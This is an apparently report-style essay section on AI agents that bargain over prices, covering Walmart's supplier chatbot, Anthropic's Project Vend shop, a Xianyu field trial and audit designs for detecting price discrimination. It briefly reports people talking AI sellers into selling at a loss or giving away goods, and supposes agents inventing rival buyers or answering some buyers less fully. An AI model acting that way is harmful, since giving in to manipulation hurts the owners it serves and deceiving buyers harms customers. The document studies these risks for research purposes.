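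### Walmart's suppliers

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers, in which Walmart's chatbot acted as the buyer and bargained with human sellers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 per cent. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent and got payment terms averaging 35 days. In return, the chatbot could offer concessions such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract.

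Walmart's 1.5 per cent saving is, on price alone, a loss to its suppliers. A supplier with $1 million of annual sales to Walmart would give up $15,000 a year. The savings figure leaves out what the longer notice was worth to suppliers, so it doesn't show whether they were better off overall. When asked, 83 per cent of the suppliers said the system was easy to use. That measures part of how the process felt to them, but not whether they got good terms.

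Suppliers also depend on Walmart more than most shoppers depend on a furniture website, so a high closing rate may mean that the chatbot made attractive offers, or that suppliers didn't dare to refuse their largest customer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask suppliers before the talks what they would accept and afterwards, in confidence, whether they would have preferred the old contract.

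### An AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, human customers dealt directly with an AI seller and paid real money for real goods. Anthropic put Claudius, a modified version of Claude, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money over time and that employees goaded Claudius into selling them things, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

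Anthropic judged the first phase by whether Claudius ran the business well. Its customers got bargains, but they may have gained less than the shop lost. Suppose a cube costs the shop $100 and Claudius sells it for $60 to someone who values it at $70. The buyer gains $10, the shop loses $40, and the joint surplus is −$30.

Some mistakes that hurt the shop were harmless to the customer. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs about $15. The customer could order the same drinks elsewhere and keep the other $85, so he was better off than if Claudius had accepted.

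PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal later talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Because they paid nothing, their surplus was the full value of what they took. Like the case of the visitor who got a car for free from ChatGPT 3.5, this shows what determined people can get from a badly protected agent, but not how the agent would treat someone who asks the price and pays it. Owners will also fix such weaknesses quickly because they lose money from them, but they have less reason to fix an agent that overcharges polite customers.

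### A registered trial on Xianyu

Weiguang Deng's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a field experiment on Xianyu, could provide randomised evidence from real listings. Deng registered it with the American Economic Association, whose registry lets researchers record their plans before they have results. In this trial, AI helps the buyers, and the sellers are ordinary users of the site.

The plan is for 100 participants to contact the sellers of 2,000 listed items. Each participant picks four suitable listings for a search term, and a computer assigns one of four conditions to each listing:

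- the participant haggles alone
- AI supplies information, and the participant writes the messages
- AI supplies information and writes the messages, which the participant can't edit
- AI supplies information and writes the messages, and the participant can edit them

Every participant bargains under all four conditions, so a good haggler can't make one condition look better than the others. The design also separates the effects of different kinds of help. For example, if buyers get a discount of 8 per cent with information alone and 11 per cent when AI messages are added, the wording adds 3 percentage points.

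Deng lists two main outcomes. The first is whether the seller makes any price concession, and a counteroffer below the posted price counts as one. The second is the discount from the posted price, which is zero if the seller doesn't move. Neither outcome requires a purchase or accounts for what the item is worth to the participant. A large discount may also reflect an inflated listing price, as a buyer's high score can in CraigslistBargain.

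The trial doesn't measure how sellers fare either, although they are the ones replying to AI-written messages, perhaps without knowing it. Thousands of Xianyu sellers have tried FishBargain, so some of the sellers assumed to be human may also be using an agent. The registry entry, dated February 2026, lists the trial as ongoing, with a planned end date of 31 May and no results.

A platform could reverse the design to test AI sellers by randomly sending each enquiry about an item to the owner or the owner's agent. It could then compare what buyers paid, how often they bought, and how they answered the SVI and questions about regret.

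### Which buyers pay more

None of these companies reports whether its agent charges some groups of buyers more than others, and an average price can't show it.

Economists developed a method for finding such differences among human car dealers. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, trained 38 testers and sent them in pairs to 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Each pair had a white man and either a black man, a black woman or a white woman. The testers were of similar age and education, dressed alike, and followed the same script for making offers and responding to prices. They did not know that the study was about discrimination. They left without buying once the dealer made a final offer or refused to continue bargaining.

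| Testers | First offer, compared with white men | Final offer, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| White women | $110 higher | $92 higher |
| Black women | $320 higher | $410 higher |
| Black men | $935 higher | $1,100 higher |

Since all the testers haggled in the same way, their bargaining can't easily explain the gaps. Haggling widened the gap for black testers. Black men started $935 behind white men and ended $1,100 behind, so dealers conceded $165 less to them in response to the same script. Even dealers who weren't hostile may have guessed that some customers would pay more or were less likely to shop around, although Ayres and Siegelman found that no single explanation fitted the results well.

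An earlier study by Ayres alone found that black women got the worst offers. It used only six testers, so one tester's manner could have made a whole group look badly treated. An audit therefore needs several testers in each group.

This is much easier with an AI seller. The testers can be accounts that send identical messages and differ only in name, profile photo, neighbourhood or type of phone. Researchers can give each group dozens of names. They can also change one signal at a time, which was impossible with people in a showroom. If an account in a rich neighbourhood gets a price of $165 for the bicycle and an otherwise identical one in a poor neighbourhood gets $150, the agent is responding to the neighbourhood.

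Identical messages still won't always get identical prices, because language models' answers vary. Suppose the gap between two accounts in a pair has a standard deviation of $20 from chance alone. Researchers would need about 126 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of $5. Software could run that many in an afternoon, much faster than testers could visit car dealers. Researchers should test the live agent as well as a laboratory copy, since the live one may have access to a buyer's profile or past purchases.

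Researchers should record more than the price. An agent could quote everyone the same price but answer some people's questions about the brakes less fully, invent rival buyers for them more often, or refuse to sell to them at all. Researchers should also try the same script on human sellers, because an agent with a $5 gap between groups may be an improvement if the people it replaces have a $20 gap.

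Testers have no real valuation, so an audit can't measure how much any buyer gained. But if an item is worth the same to two buyers, the difference in the prices they pay is also the difference in their surplus.

A fixed script also removes differences in how people haggle, which may affect prices more than the agent's response to their profiles does. In Shen and Jin's scenarios, people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds were especially likely to defer to an algorithm's price. Suppose that in real sales, richer buyers pay an average of $158 and poorer buyers $166 for the same bicycle, but accounts with richer and poorer profiles pay $158 and $161 when they all follow one script. The agent's response to the buyer's profile would explain about $3 of the $8 gap, and the other $5 would come mostly from what the buyers wrote. An owner could remove the $3 by hiding buyers' profiles from the agent,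 but removing the $5 would require the agent to stop charging people more because they are worse at haggling.
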